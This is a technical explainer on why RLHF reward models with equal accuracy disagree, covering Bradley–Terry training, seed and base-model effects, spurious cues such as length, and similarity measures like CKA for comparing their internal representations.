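# Comparing the internal features of reward models that disagree

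## What reward models compute and why equally accurate ones can differ

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to reflect how much people would approve of the response. Developers use these scores to train language models, because human judges cannot rate every response that a training run produces. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the standard early example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. Labellers wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and a language model learned to imitate those answers. Labellers then ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which of any two answers they would prefer. Finally, OpenAI trained the first model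 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

The language model whose responses are scored is called the policy. Developers can also leave the policy unchanged and filter its output. In best-of-n, they draw n responses to a prompt, score each with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring one. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used values of n up to 64. Both training and filtering select for high scores, so they favor responses that the reward model overrates as well as good ones.

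Developers still use reward models learned from human preferences, but they now have other ways to score responses. In mathematics and coding, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, a program can often check an answer against a known solution, and for open-ended tasks some developers have a language model grade responses against a written rubric.

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on preference pairs held out from training. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. Two reward models with the same accuracy, even if trained on the same pairs, can score a new response very differently because of how developers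 built and trained them.

### From activation to score

Reward models rarely start from nothing. Developers take an existing language model, the base model, and remove its final layer, which turns the network's internal state into a prediction of the next word. In its place they put a far smaller layer, the score head. When the network has read the prompt and the response, its state at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word) is a long list of numbers, the final activation h. The score head multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

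r = w·h + b

Across the eight open reward models in *HARVE* (2026), h ranges from 1,024 entries in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 6,144 in the largest (20 billion). The weight vector w has the same length as h. *CRISP* (2026) follows the common practice of starting w from random values, then training the head and the whole network beneath it together.

w is one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. The score rises when h moves along w and stays the same when h moves at right angles to it. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) treats w as the natural axis for studying a reward model, since any internal quantity matters to the score only through its effect along w. But the layers below the linear head are nonlinear, so the size of a component's contribution along w is a poor guide to the effect of removing it. Some reward models also have more complex heads. ArmoRM, one of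 the two models Nadaf examines, scores 19 objectives separately and combines them in proportions that depend on the prompt.

Reducing 4,096 numbers to a single score discards nearly all the information in them. Two reward models can give a response the same score because of different properties of the text, and nobody could tell from the scores alone.

### Learning from pairs

Raters supply choices, not scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a strength e^r and makes the chance of winning a comparison proportional to strength:

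P(response 1 beats response 2) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the rater's actual choice:

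loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. Pairs that the model ranks incorrectly have a large effect on its updates, while those it already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing. The labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

Only the difference between two scores appears in the loss, and both scores belong to the same prompt. Add any quantity C(x) that depends on the prompt x alone to every score, and it cancels:

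(r₁ + C(x)) − (r₂ + C(x)) = r₁ − r₂

A reward model could therefore add ten points to every answer to a cooking question and fit the data just as well. The simplest such shift is the constant b in the score head, which the loss does not constrain. For InstructGPT, OpenAI shifted the reward model's scores so that the labellers' own answers averaged zero. Eisenstein and colleagues needed a stronger fix because they wanted to take the median score of several reward models, which means little if each model has its own C(x). They added a small penalty on the square of r_chosen + r_rejected, which pulls the average score of each pair towards zero.

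With a single reward model, best-of-n picks the same response whatever C(x) is, and training is unaffected because the policy cannot change the prompt. But when we compare the raw scores of two reward models across many prompts, C(x) creates differences that have no bearing on which response either model would select. We have to remove these differences before we can measure disagreement. A difference in scale, however, can affect training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that RLHF balances the score against a penalty for drifting away from the original policy, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty. Two reward models that rank every pair identically can therefore still produce different policies if their scales differ.

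*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the general principle. Some reward functions induce exactly the same preferences, so no amount of preference data can distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless as long as every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in use. The ambiguity from C(x) meets that condition for policy training, but the next kind of ambiguity does not.

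### Two rewards that fit the same data

Suppose the final activation had only two entries, the quality q of a response and its length l in hundreds of words, so that the score is r = w_q·q + w_l·l. In every training pair, the better response is one point higher in quality and a hundred words longer, and raters pick it 73% of the time. The score difference is then w_q + w_l on every pair, and the loss is lowest whenever w_q + w_l = 1. Rewarding only quality (w_q = 1, w_l = 0) satisfies this, as does rewarding only length (w_q = 0, w_l = 1) or any mixture in between.

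A new prompt has two candidate responses, a good one of 100 words and a padded one of 300 words that is one point worse.

| Reward function | w_q | w_l | Score difference on every training pair | Good minus padded response | Probability that the good one wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward quality | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 73% |
| Even mixture | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| Reward length | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 12% |

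The three reward models are equally accurate on held-out pairs that resemble the training pairs, so more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. They disagree on the long bad answer. The good response scores higher only if quality carries more than two thirds of the weight, so even a reward model that gives most of its weight to quality can prefer the bad answer. Best-of-n with "reward length" would pick the padded response every time.

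D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this situation underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the training data favour the wrong solution. Their example of a structural failure is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks contained information about the doctor's judgement, so the most accurate model had to use them, and a second training run would very likely have repeated the mistake.

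Comparing reward models can reveal underspecification because it makes them disagree. A structural failure tends to make them agree on the same error, which a comparison won't expose. Real preference data probably contain both problems. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites counts from open preference datasets in which raters chose the longer response 56% to 63% of the time. Length alone is therefore a weak but real predictor of approval, though the data may only loosely determine how much weight it deserves once quality is known.

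### Cues and features

A cue is an observable property of a response, such as its length. It is spurious when it predicts approval in the training data without making the response better. A feature is a direction in the network's activations that represents some property of the text. Features need not correspond one-to-one with cues, since a network may have several features that respond to length, or one that mixes length with thoroughness.

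Length, style and sycophancy are three recurring cues, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with answers to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. For length, it compares a one-line answer about the heart, muscles and stress with a version several times as long that makes much the same points in more elaborate words. For style, it turns a plain sentence listing three benefits into a numbered list. For sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user, it gives an answer that opens by congratulating the user on an insightful question.

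Each of these cues can accompany approval for a good reason. Longer answers are often more complete, numbered steps help someone following a recipe, and agreeing with a user who is right is correct. The same cues mislead when the extra words are padding, when an argument needs connected prose, or when the user is wrong. Lamparth and colleagues define "spurious" in a way that allows for this. They call a cue spurious on a given set of responses if it gives no further information about the true reward once the prompt and all the other listed properties are known. A cue can therefore be spurious on one set of responses but not on another. Length is partly informative, so it is seldom clearly one or the other.

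Whether a refusal is good can depend heavily on context. Refusing is right when a request is dangerous, but in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies that put heavy weight on harmlessness also refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used to train them rewarded these refusals, while a second harmlessness model not used in training penalised them.

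### What can differ between two reward models

The fine-tuning seed is the smallest difference. This random number sets the starting values of the score head and the order of the preference pairs in training. In the quality-and-length example, it can decide which property the model ends up rewarding. The two properties differ by the same amount in every pair, so each training step changes w_q and w_l equally, and the gap between them stays at its starting value. A run that starts at (0.5, −0.5) ends at "reward quality", and a run that starts at (−0.5, 0.5) ends at "reward length". Real training also changes the activations, and runs seldom differ this sharply.

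The pretraining seed has the same effect one stage earlier, when the base model learns from general text. To isolate this effect, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in this seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times on preferences. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data but diverged on the outputs of policies, and they diverged more when their pretraining seeds differed. The toy example suggests why pretraining might matter. If both weights start at zero but the network represents length three times as strongly as quality, training ends with a reward that is nine tenths length. If the strengths are swapped, the reward is nine tenths quality, which is enough to rank the padded answer correctly.

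Base models such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama differ in architecture and pretraining text as well as in seed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data. Among one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama-based model variants of "Freedom". Neither answer is clearly wrong, so some disagreements between reward models may not be caused by a spurious cue.

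Finally, the preference data can differ. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models tend to score text from their own base model slightly higher, and that the choice of preference data has a separate effect on their scores. Data can also remove an ambiguity. If the toy example also included some pairs in which the better response is a hundred words shorter, "reward quality" would be the only solution left.

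In practice, engineers need to know how much of the disagreement between reward models comes from cues they can identify and fix directly. They can start by measuring the disagreement and comparing the models' internal representations, then use tests for length, style and sycophancy to find candidate cues. Because a cue can accompany a disagreement without producing it, each candidate needs a causal test, in which someone changes the cue, or the features that carry it, and checks whether the disagreement shrinks. The last steps are to repair the model and check that it has not come to rely on some other cue.

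## Measuring how much reward models disagree, and what they differ in

To explain why two reward models disagree, an engineer first needs to know how much they disagree and on which responses. The engineer can start by having both models score several responses to each of at least a few hundred prompts. The raw scores will differ for almost every response, mostly for reasons that don't affect which response either model selects.

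### Making the scores comparable

Two corrections remove most of the irrelevant differences. Subtracting a model's average score for the responses to a prompt removes the prompt-level offset C(x), which the training loss leaves free. Dividing the centred scores by their standard deviation s removes the difference in scale:

z(x, y) = (r(x, y) − average score for x) / s

Each model needs a single s for all prompts, because a separate s for each prompt would make tiny differences look large on prompts where the model gives all the responses nearly equal scores.

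Some researchers instead use min–max scaling, which maps a model's lowest score to 0 and its highest to 1. One extreme score can then compress all the others into a narrow band, so that in a comparison the model seems to have hardly any preferences. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) suggests that this compression is why min–max scaling gave uneven results in its experiments on adjusting rewards for steering a language model.

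The formal basis for both corrections comes from reinforcement learning. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). EPIC first puts each reward function into a standard form that removes "potential shaping", a type of change to the reward that leaves the best policy the same. It then computes the Pearson correlation between the two results, which ignores scale. When a whole response counts as one action, shaping can only add a quantity that depends on the prompt, so putting the rewards into standard form amounts to removing C(x). EPIC is a pseudometric, so two different reward functions can be at distance zero. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls this property ideal for recognising reward functions that are equivalent despite different numerical values.

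Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten score heads on the same 50,000 or so preference pairs and scored test pairs with each. The variance of the ten scores for a preferred response averaged more than 4, equivalent to a standard deviation of about two points. The heads differed in more than their offsets, because the gap between the preferred and the rejected response also varied substantially from head to head, and offsets cancel out of that gap. Differences in scale alone could make the gaps vary, so the result does not establish that the heads ranked responses differently. All ten heads also shared one frozen Gemma network with two billion parameters, so they could differ only in their weight vectors w and constants b, whereas separately trained networks can differ in many more ways.

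Correcting for scale also discards some information. The Bradley–Terry model turns score gaps into probabilities, so a model with a larger spread predicts raters' preferences with more confidence, whether or not it is right. The spread affects training too. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a reward model based on Gemma 2B spread its scores more widely than the other reward models tested for every starting policy, and the policies trained on it made the largest gains on the score they were optimising. Because that model was inaccurate, those gains did not lead to higher true reward. Engineers should therefore record s for each model before dividing by it.

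### Counting disagreements

Rankings within a prompt need neither correction, because adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number doesn't change the order, so they are the safest basis for comparison. There are three common ways to compare them.

A rank correlation summarises how similar two orderings are, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's τ is the share of response pairs that the models order the same way minus the share that they order differently (flipped pairs). Without ties, the share of flipped pairs equals (1 − τ)/2, so a τ of 0.6 means that one pair in five is flipped. Best-of-n agreement is the share of prompts on which both models give their highest score to the same one of n responses. Two random rankings would agree on the top response for one prompt in n,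 on average.

These measures can point in opposite directions. Suppose reward model 1 ranks five responses A, B, C, D, E from best to worst:

| Ranking by the other model | Flipped pairs (of 10) | Kendall's τ | Spearman | Same best-of-5 winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D, E | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | No |
| A, B, E, D, C | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes |

For best-of-n, the first row shows the worse disagreement, even though its correlations are higher. Policy training depends on more of the ranking, because the policy learns from the scores of all the responses it samples, including mediocre ones. An evaluation should include both a correlation and how often the reward models pick the same winner.

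Many flips are close to ties. If one model scores response A 0.05 above response B and the other scores it 0.05 below, the flip is almost uninformative, whereas gaps of +2 and −2 are a real disagreement. Counting only flips where both gaps exceed some minimum size excludes the trivial ones.

A disagreement rate also needs a baseline, because a reward model can be inconsistent with itself. *RMGAP* (2026), a test of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, rewords prompts and measures whether a model still ranks the responses in the same order. A model can still pick the right response but rank the others differently when the wording changes. If two models differ no more than each differs from itself across paraphrases, there may be little to explain.

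The choice of responses matters as much as the choice of metric. Held-out preference pairs resemble the training data, where models that fit the data equally well can differ least. It is more important to test the reward models on responses they will score in practice, such as best-of-n winners or samples from a policy at several points during its training. Measuring disagreement on both kinds of responses shows how much it grows when responses are optimised against the score.

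### Finding the disagreements worth reading

A rate says how often two models disagree but not why, and nobody can read thousands of flipped pairs. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, pick out the most extreme cases automatically. For reward models A and B with normalised scores a and b, they compute the discrepancy for every pair of responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt:

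D = | [a(y₁) − a(y₂)] − [b(y₁) − b(y₂)] |

They then keep the response pairs with the largest D. For their experiment, they drew 1,000 prompts from a pool built from six public benchmarks, which they had rewritten in case the reward models had seen the originals. Five language models, drawn at random from a pool of twenty, answered each prompt, which gave 10,000 possible pairs of responses. Ten public reward models scored every response. Keeping the top ten pairs for each of the 45 combinations of two reward models left 450 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which response in each pair was better. A reward model won a point only when it agreed with the judge and the other reward model did not.

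The best reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, agreed with the judge on 91.6% of its disputed pairs, and the worst, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, on 24.9%. The latter ranked much higher on RewardBench 2, an ordinary test with fixed pairs. The 24.9% covers only the model's most extreme disagreements with other models, and in each of these the judge could agree with only one of the two models. It therefore doesn't mean that the model is wrong about three quarters of all responses.

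Reading the selected pairs can also suggest explanations to test. Luo and colleagues read several of the disputed pairs and found that some reward models favoured short answers when the question called for a fuller one. In one example, about a lemming jumping off a cliff, both answers debunked the myth of mass suicide, but a Skywork model preferred the shorter answer and the judge chose the longer. Language-model judges may themselves favour longer answers. On a sample of 200 pairs, the judge, Claude, agreed with the majority vote of three human researchers 94.5% of the time, which rules out a large bias peculiar to Claude but not one it shares with people.

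Using the method to diagnose disagreements calls for three changes. The first is to keep only flips, the pairs where the two models prefer different responses. D can be large even when both models prefer the same response: gaps of +0.9 and +0.1 give a D of 0.8, while a flip of +0.3 against −0.3 gives only 0.6. Such pairs probably mattered little in the original experiment, because the ten agreement rates average 50%, as they would if nearly every selected pair were a flip. The second change is to centre the scores by prompt before normalising them. Luo and colleagues apply min–max scaling to raw scores from all prompts together, so a model whose offset C(x) varies a lot from prompt to prompt gets a wide range and artificially small gaps. The third is to measure how common a cue is on a random sample of flips. The method selects extreme pairs, so finding that 30 of 50 involve length does not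 show how often length is involved in flips generally.

The disputed pairs can also serve as training data. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 of them, using the judge's labels, its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, but its score for staying on topic fell by 5.4 points.

### What a random seed changes

Public reward models differ in many ways, so a disagreement between two of them could have many causes. The seed experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues varied far less. They pretrained T5 five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters) and fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models for each combination of size and task. For two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and continuing a conversation as a helpful assistant, the reward models learned from human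 preference pairs. The third task was writing news summaries that stay faithful to the article. Its reward models learned from labels on individual examples, so they had no free offset.

On ordinary test data for the two preference tasks, accuracies within each group of 25 had standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. The differences appeared when each reward model chose the best of 16 responses sampled from a policy:

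| Task | Model size | Average test accuracy | Same winner, shared pretraining seed | Same winner, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220 million | 65.8% | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Reddit summaries | 770 million | 69.3% | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| Reddit summaries | 3 billion | 71.4% | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Helpful dialogue | 220 million | 66.7% | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| Helpful dialogue | 770 million | 68.5% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
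| Helpful dialogue | 3 billion | 69.2% | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners more than half the time on both tasks and at every size, though they still agreed much more often than the roughly 6% expected by chance. When there were only two responses to choose from, models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on 19% to 22% of pairs, and models that shared a pretraining seed disagreed on 10% to 14%. Models that disagree on a modest share of pairs can therefore disagree often about the best response as the number of candidates grows.

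The table also shows that larger models agreed less often than smaller ones when they shared a pretraining seed, while agreement across pretraining seeds hardly changed with size. At 3 billion parameters, changing only the fine-tuning seed led to a different winner on 43% of the summarisation prompts, compared with 60% when the pretraining seed differed too. So most of the disagreement at that size appeared even when the models began fine-tuning from the same network. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and all three are small by today's standards.

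Choosing a different winner does little harm if the two responses are about equally good, so the rewards matter too. In summarisation with the 3-billion-parameter models, best-of-64 raised the average score from 0.67 to 2.88 according to the reward model that chose the winners. Models with the same pretraining seed scored those winners at 2.63 on average, and models with other pretraining seeds scored them at 2.35, which is only about three quarters of the original improvement. Some shortfall is inevitable because the highest of 64 noisy scores tends to be an overestimate. But the shortfall was about twice as large when the pretraining seed differed, which means that models sharing a seed also share some of their overestimates.

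Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on. After every 2,000 steps of policy training, they sampled five summaries per prompt and computed the Spearman correlation between the reward models' rankings. The correlation fell furthest when the penalty for drifting from the original policy was weak, and it was lower throughout for reward models with different pretraining seeds. The policy was moving towards text that the preference data did little to constrain, so the scores depended more on how each reward model extrapolated from that data.

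The five copies of T5, each pretrained with a different seed, differed in their training text as well as in their starting values. Pretraining ended before any copy had seen the whole corpus, and the pretraining seed decided which part each copy saw. All the text came from the same source.

### Errors that every model shares

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should cancel some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and took the mean, the median or a more cautious combination of their scores. When 3-billion-parameter reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, the summaries chosen by a single model beat the original policy's on 85.3% of prompts. An ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed reached 87.3%, and one that varied the pretraining seed reached 90.0%. The judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same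 preference data, so it may have had some of the same faults. PaLM 2, a separate language model, also favoured ensembles over single models, but it detected more cases in which responses got worse as policies drifted further from the original one.

Those failures followed recognisable patterns. In the dialogue task, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, but the share rose to roughly 50% for the policies trained on three of the five ensemble members and for the policy trained on the ensemble. In the Reddit task, summaries from the ensemble's policy doubled in length, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. In the news task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they had fewer facts to get wrong.

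Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to errors that the ensemble members share. Earlier research had found that ensemble members disagree usefully about borderline cases but can agree with high confidence on inputs very different from their training data. Policy training pushes text toward such inputs, and the members then extrapolate in the same way.

Lists are an especially difficult case because the preference data showed no obvious sign of a problem. About 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, so an engineer who checked whether raters favoured lists would have found no difference. By contrast, preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and training amplified this difference into a doubling of length.

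The toy reward from the previous section, r = w_q·q + w_l·l, makes the consequence for any comparison of reward models explicit. Suppose two models give quality the same weight but give length the weights w_l and w_l′. For any two responses whose lengths differ by Δl, the models' score gaps differ by

(w_l − w_l′) · Δl

Disagreement depends on how much the weight of a cue varies between models, not on its average size. If both models give length a weight of 0.5, the difference is zero, and both will choose the same padded answer. A low disagreement rate may therefore mean that the models are sound or that they are wrong in the same way. However many models they compare, engineers need tests that vary a cue and measure each model's score separately to find shared errors.

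### What reward models inherit from their base models

Changing the seed has only a slight effect compared with changing the base model. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared ten public reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 family. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used it to score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 256,000 tokens for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama. This covers every one-token answer, so the result does not depend on which responses were sampled. They then computed Kendall's τ between the models' rankings of the tokens shared by both vocabularies.

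All the correlations were positive, but they varied widely. On its own, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens. The ten models also differed in developer, size and quality, so this figure may partly reflect those differences. When the analysis included each model's position on the RewardBench leaderboard, that position explained most of the pattern and the base model added little (p < 0.10). The two factors are hard to separate in this sample because the three highest-ranked models were all 27-billion-parameter Gemmas and the next six were Llamas with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

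The follow-up by Christian and colleagues in 2026 gives stronger evidence. They used dictionaries validated by psychologists to sort words into agency (individual goals, as in "freedom", "success" and "ability") and communion (relationships, as in "love", "family" and "friendship"). Across 27 ways of asking for the best thing in the world, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the researchers asked for the worst thing, so the models were not just reacting to particular words. The effect was medium-sized, and both families had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

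The language models showed the same leanings before any reward training. Llama gave agency words relatively high probability as answers to these prompts, and Gemma did the same for communion words. This was true of both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions.

To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical preference data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start. Training on about 77,000 pairs narrowed it, with agency words rising in the Gemma-based model and communion words in the Llama-based one, but both models stopped shifting about a third of the way through, while a gap remained. With a different dataset in several sizes, the gap shrank as the data grew, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to overcome it.

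That number does not hold in general. A third reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and its gap from the other two remained after training on about 100,000 pairs. Two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed markedly after another group trained them on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the base model's leanings too. Christian and colleagues fixed the random seeds in their own runs, so their results do not show how much changing only the seed would have moved each gap.

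### Are differences in values spurious cues?

A preference for "freedom" over "love" is an identifiable property of a reward model and can produce disagreements, but it is harder to say whether it is a fault. A cue is spurious, in Lamparth and colleagues' sense, only in comparison with a true reward. People can broadly agree on what the true reward should be for padding, but they may not agree on what it should be for the greatest thing in the world, in which case nobody can say which model is wrong.

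The Llama-based and Gemma-based models moved towards each other when trained on the same data, so the preference pairs must have contained some information about how to weigh these words. To that extent, the initial gap came from too little data, which left the models relying on tendencies from their base models. The gap that remains after training on a lot of data is harder to interpret. Raters might disagree about how to weigh these words, or the pairs might not include comparisons that test it.

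Whether a leaning towards agency is a problem also depends on the setting. It does no clear harm in an answer about the greatest thing in the world. But if it also raised the score of advice to leave a family business when the user had asked how to keep it together, the model would be rewarding a theme at the expense of the request, and the leaning would be spurious in the ordinary sense. One-word answers can't show whether this happens. Christian and colleagues found similar patterns when they searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, but these were still far shorter than ordinary responses. An engineer could write pairs of full-length answers that match in quality and differ in theme, then check whether the two reward models still disagree in the same way.

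Other inherited tendencies are easier to classify as errors. The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues found that most of the ten models gave higher scores to words that are more common in English, even as answers to a question about the worst thing ever. How common a word is has no bearing on whether it is a good answer. Part of the effect arises because positive words are more common, but after controlling for this, the study still found the effect in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Two models from the same developer, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama, also placed words for minority groups among their lowest-scoring answers to the question about the greatest thing. This is plainly an error, but because both models make it, comparing their rankings would do little to reveal it.

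If two reward models differ over padding, an engineer knows what to fix, but if they differ over agency and communion, someone must first decide what the right balance is. A reward model cannot make that decision, so a tally of fixable cues should list value differences separately.

### What each comparison can isolate

The conclusions that a disagreement can support depend on which models are compared. Two reward models downloaded from the internet usually differ in base model, size, preference data and training method all at once, so comparing them is useful for finding candidate cues but gives poor evidence about where a cue comes from. Controlled comparisons change one of these factors at a time. Each one needs repeated runs with different fine-tuning seeds, because seed variation affects all of them.

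| What differs | What stays the same | What the comparison can isolate | What remains mixed together or hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Pretrained network and preference pairs | Ambiguity that the preference data leave when every model starts from the same network | Errors that come from the shared network or from the data, since all the models are likely to have them |
| Pretraining seed | Architecture, source of pretraining text and preference pairs | The effect of what one pretraining run happened to learn, after subtracting the disagreement between fine-tuning seeds | Starting values and the sample of text, which changed together in the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues |
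| Base model | Preference pairs and training settings | The total effect of what a reward model inherits, including leanings in values | Architecture, vocabulary, size, pretraining text and instruction tuning, any of which could be responsible |
| Preference data | Base model and training settings | What a particular set of raters and prompts teaches, including spurious cues that the data actively favour | Raters, prompts, response sources and amount of data, unless the datasets match on all but one of these |

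## Comparing whole representations with similarity scores

Two reward models that disagree about a response may represent it differently, or they may represent it the same way but give different weight to what they represent. Comparing their activations can help distinguish these cases. An engineer runs the same n responses through both models and records the final activation for each response. This produces two tables, X for one model and Y for the other, with a row for each response and a column for each neuron. A similarity score measures how alike X and Y are with a single number.

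### Why neurons do not line up

The most obvious approach, comparing the fifth column of X with the fifth column of Y, fails because the order of neurons is arbitrary. If someone swaps two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same function. The score head allows far more freedom than this. For any invertible matrix A, replacing h with Ah and w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw leaves every score unchanged:

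((A⁻¹)ᵀw)·(Ah) = w·h

Two networks can therefore hold the same information along different axes. Reward models fine-tuned from one base model start with the same axes, but the training loss doesn't keep those axes aligned.

A useful score ignores transformations that don't matter, but researchers disagree about which ones those are. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue that a score should ignore rotations (including reflections and reorderings of neurons) and uniform scaling, but should change when some directions are stretched more than others. They give two reasons. First, gradient descent learns faster along directions in which activations vary a lot, so stretching a direction affects training. Second, a score that ignores every invertible linear transformation can't distinguish between networks once a layer has at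 least as many neurons as there are examples. For a reward model with 4,096 entries in h, such a score would need many more than 4,096 responses.

### Three ways to score similarity

Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) takes four steps:

1. Subtract each column's mean from that column, in both X and Y.
2. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Entry (i, j) of K is the dot product of responses i and j in the first model, which measures how similarly that model represents them.
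3. Multiply each entry of K by the matching entry of L and add up the products.
4. Divide by the square root of the sum of squared entries of K, and by the same quantity for L.

In matrix notation, where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

CKA is 1 when K and L are proportional and 0 when no column of X correlates with any column of Y. Step 2 compares responses only within each network, so the two networks' neurons don't have to match up and the networks can have different widths.

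Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible. It records the correlation, ρ₁, then repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, which gives ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on. The simplest summary is the mean of these correlations, but it gives a barely active direction as much influence as a dominant one. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) takes a weighted average instead:

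PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |uᵢ·xⱼ|

Here uᵢ is the i-th weighted sum of X's columns, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ is the j-th column of X. Directions that account for more of X's activity get more weight.

Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over. After centring both tables and scaling them so that ‖X‖_F = ‖Y‖_F = 1, the squared distance is

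d² = min over rotations R of ‖Y − XR‖²_F = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It runs from 0 for activations that match after rotation to 2 for unrelated ones.

A small example shows how far these measures can diverge. Suppose each network's activations vary along two uncorrelated directions, one with variance 100 and the other with variance 1. The two networks share the high-variance direction, but their low-variance directions are unrelated.

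| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores uniform scaling | Ignores uneven stretching | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Yes | Yes | No | 0.9999 |
| Mean CCA | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.50 |
| PWCCA | No | Yes | No | 0.91 |
| Procrustes (squared, after scaling) | Yes | Yes | No | 0.02 (0 means identical) |

If both score heads use only the low-variance direction, the two reward models' scores are unrelated even though CKA is almost exactly 1. PWCCA can change when a representation is rotated, because its weights are sums of absolute values over individual neurons.

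### Whether the scores track behaviour

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random initialisation. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, PWCCA 11.1% and mean CCA 1.4%. The gap was much smaller for transformers, which most reward models are built on, and every measure did reasonably well there.

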